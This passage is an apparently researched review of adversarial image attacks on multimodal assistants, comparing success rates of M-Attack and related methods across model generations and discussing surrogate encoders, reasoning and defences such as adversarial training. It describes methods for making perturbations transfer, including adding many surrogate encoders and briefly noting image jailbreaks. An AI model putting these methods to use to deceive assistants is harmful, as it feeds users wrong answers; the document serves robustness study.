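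The weakest attack in the newer study scored at most 3% on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the same lenient threshold, so the threshold alone does not produce successes. The assistants therefore picked up content from the target pictures, though often only the general subject.

In another way, the measure understates the harm. If an assistant mistakes a castle for a lorry when the attacker wanted a cat, the attack counts as a failure even though the customer gets a wrong answer. Vague answers also count as failures. Li and colleagues looked at failed attempts by three older attacks and found descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's. So if an attack has a 60% success rate, the assistant may also have described some of the other 40% of pictures wrongly or vaguely.

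### Newer assistants are not always harder to fool

The 40% rates on GPT-6 look like a large improvement over GPT-4o, and it is tempting to credit a new defence. The same attack gives a different picture for other providers:

| Provider | M-Attack on earlier assistants | M-Attack on newer assistants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-5 98% | GPT-6 Astra 40%, GPT-6.1 Sol 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 85% |
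| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 78% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 88% |

Claude was the hardest of these assistants to fool and became one of the easiest. Anthropic is unlikely to have had an effective defence against this attack in 2025 and then removed it, so the low success rates on the older Claude models probably had another cause.

The judge also changed between the two columns, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol. A stricter judge could explain some of OpenAI's drop, but it can't explain most of it, because success rates on Claude, Gemini and Grok were high under the new judge.

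### Different encoders

An attack transfers poorly if the assistant's encoder responds to different features from the surrogates'. This effect can be large. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 on older assistants, using four pairs of public encoders as surrogates. On Claude 3.7, one pair succeeded 70% of the time, while the other three succeeded 5%, 6% and 16% of the time. The same pair had the lowest success rate of the four on GPT-4o (79%) and Gemini 2.5 (59%).

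Claude 3.7 appeared to resist most of these attacks largely because the surrogates were a poor match for it. Someone who tried only one of the three weaker pairs would have concluded that it was very robust.

The same may be partly true of GPT-6. Zhao and colleagues used four CLIP encoders for their main results. When they added two public models of other kinds, the attack's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. Repeated runs varied enough that each rise could be noise, but the fact that all three rates rose is some evidence that the added models helped.

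Zhang and colleagues examined why encoders disagree. They mapped which parts of a picture mattered most to each model, then compared the top 20% of regions in each map. The measure was the overlap divided by the total area that the two sets of regions cover:

| Models compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| SigLIP (a public encoder) and a large CLIP encoder | 0.156 |
| SigLIP and a smaller CLIP encoder | 0.095 |
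| LLaVA and the large CLIP encoder | 0.112 |
| LLaVA and regions that CLIP links to a caption of the picture | 0.223 |

Two random sets of regions would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of the picture and together cover 36%. For most of these models, the regions therefore overlapped little more than chance would predict. The last row has a higher score, and Zhang and colleagues use it to improve their attack by concentrating the perturbation on whatever a caption mentions. But attention maps are only indirect evidence about transfer. M-Attack succeeds on many assistants even though its surrogates' attention maps probably differ from theirs in the same way.

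### Adding more surrogates

An attacker who does not know which encoder an assistant uses can attack many at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much this helps. They made targeted examples on up to 64 ordinary image classifiers, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on seven others. The success rate followed a simple rule:

success rate = α · log T + C

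T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target model and the chosen label. Under this rule, every doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gave a success rate of 10% and each doubling added 8 points, 64 surrogates would give 58%. The rule cannot hold for every T, because no rate can exceed 100%.

The researchers also prove that a perturbation optimised on T randomly chosen models approaches the best one for all such models as T grows. They acknowledge that their public models were not an independent random sample, so the proof makes the trend plausible but does not explain why it is logarithmic. Simply averaging the gradients of many models causes problems in practice because the gradients partly cancel. The logarithmic trend held only for attack methods that search for directions the models share.

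For commercial assistants, Liu and colleagues used 12 CLIP encoders and asked a judge whether the description mentioned the chosen object. These are the averages over five objects, calculated from their results:

| Assistant | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 90% on GPT-4o holds for cats, ships and birds at 16/255, but not for deer (89%) or cars (52%).

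M-Attack used three surrogates and succeeded only 29% of the time on Claude 3.5. The two tests are not directly comparable because getting an assistant to mention a cat is easier than getting it to describe a particular picture of one. Still, the gap is further evidence that Claude's resistance depended on the choice of surrogates.

With more surrogates, the perturbation also starts to look like the target object. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is finding features that many models share. The resemblance also makes it less clear what counts as an adversarial example, since an assistant that mentions a faint cat in the sky of a photograph has not entirely misread the image. They partly address this with a stricter measure that rejects visibly corrupted images. At 8/255, the attack succeeded under that measure more than 30% of the time for most of the objects.

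Using more surrogates also helped against known defences. Increasing the number of classifiers from a few to many raised the success rate by more than 70% against the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, more than 30% against DiffPure and more than 20% against two adversarially trained networks. These increases appear to be in percentage points. Liu and colleagues say that this breaks adversarial training, but both networks were trained with the older, single-step method, so the test provides little evidence about models trained with a multi-step attack.

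The protection a provider gets from using an unusual encoder will probably weaken over time, because attackers can add every new public encoder to their collection, and one of them may resemble the provider's.

### Changing the internal representation directly

Research on a different kind of attack might seem to offer providers more hope. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compared perturbations of a model's input with perturbations of its internal representation, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They begin with two networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange their internal numbers differently:

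first network: w · φ(x)

second network: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the first network's representation of the input, w is a list of weights and Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so both networks always give the same output, and a perturbation of x affects them equally. But if an attacker adds the change that most damages the first network directly to both networks' representations, it does only cos θ times as much damage to the second network, where θ is the angle between w and Qw.

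For a random rotation, the typical size of this fraction is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of values in the representation. With 1,000 values, it is about 2.5%. Half the time, the change helps the second network instead of harming it.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with real networks. They trained ten classifiers with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Perturbations of the images transferred between the networks, while perturbations of the hidden layers worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

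This does not protect assistants from M-Attack, which uses the surrogate's embedding to decide which pixels to change. The attacker then sends the altered picture to the assistant, whose own encoder processes it. An outside attacker cannot edit an assistant's internal numbers directly.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture is more like a change to the language model's internal state than like ordinary input. They say this explains why, in two earlier studies, pictures designed to make one open assistant break its rules did not work on another. They also found that such attacks can transfer when two assistants represent pictures in very similar ways.

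M-Attack's high success rates are hard to reconcile with a general rule that image attacks on assistants do not transfer. Whether an attack transfers may depend on the attacker's goal. Making an assistant identify an image as a cat relies on features that many encoders share, while making it produce particular words relies on how one language model responds to its encoder. The two attacks on Bard fit this explanation, since the one aimed at encoders succeeded more than twice as often as the one aimed at producing a chosen sentence.

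### More reasoning

Newer assistants also tend to reason at length before answering, which might give them a chance to notice that something is wrong. The evidence so far suggests that this helps very little. M-Attack did about as well on reasoning models as on similar models without reasoning:

| Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: 78% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 81% |
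| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 37% | Claude 3.7 Thinking: 35% |
| GPT-5, low effort: 98% | GPT-5, high effort: 93% |

All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 100% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort.

Li and colleagues think this is because the reasoning takes place in text, after the encoder has misread the picture. OpenAI's o3 can go back and inspect parts of an image, but M-Attack-V2 still fooled it 98% of the time. In one example, o3 marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the target picture.

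Reasoning also probably doesn't explain GPT-6's lower rates, because Zhao and colleagues ran all three GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort. They compared effort levels only on GPT-5, so more reasoning could still help GPT-6.

### Deliberate training

OpenAI could also have trained GPT-6's encoder to resist perturbations. It would have had plenty of adversarial images to train on, since Dong and colleagues published theirs with their code in *Attack Bard* (2023), and Li and colleagues released theirs in 2025. A model trained on such images might resist M-Attack but remain weaker against a newer method. The jump on GPT-6 Luna from 24% with M-Attack to 76% with M-Attack-V2 would fit that pattern, but M-Attack-V2 outperforms M-Attack on every assistant, so the jump is not evidence of such training.

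Dong and colleagues argued in 2023 that adversarial training is poorly suited to large models, partly because it often takes ten times as long as ordinary training, and they recommended preprocessing instead. Training time is a weaker objection for assistants, because a provider can fine-tune only the vision encoder, as FARE and TeCoA do.

The results at 4/255 are slight evidence that the three GPT-6 models don't use a robust encoder of that kind. In the earlier tests on LLaVA, adversarial examples made with an ordinary CLIP encoder almost never worked on the robust ones. M-Attack-V2 also uses ordinary encoders, yet at 4/255 it made the GPT-6 models describe a chosen picture 13% to 20% of the time, and making a model do that is harder than causing any error. But M-Attack-V2 is a much stronger attack than the one used in the LLaVA tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

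Preprocessing could also have lowered the rates, since even light purification had reduced M-Attack-V2's success on older assistants. Success rates alone cannot show whether the cause was purification, a robust encoder or an unfamiliar encoder.

Zhao and colleagues used only ordinary surrogates. Robust surrogates would be a better test, because they helped so much against robust classifiers in Djilani and colleagues' experiments. If images made on robust encoders fooled GPT-6 more often than images made on ordinary versions of the same encoders, deliberate training would become a more likely explanation.
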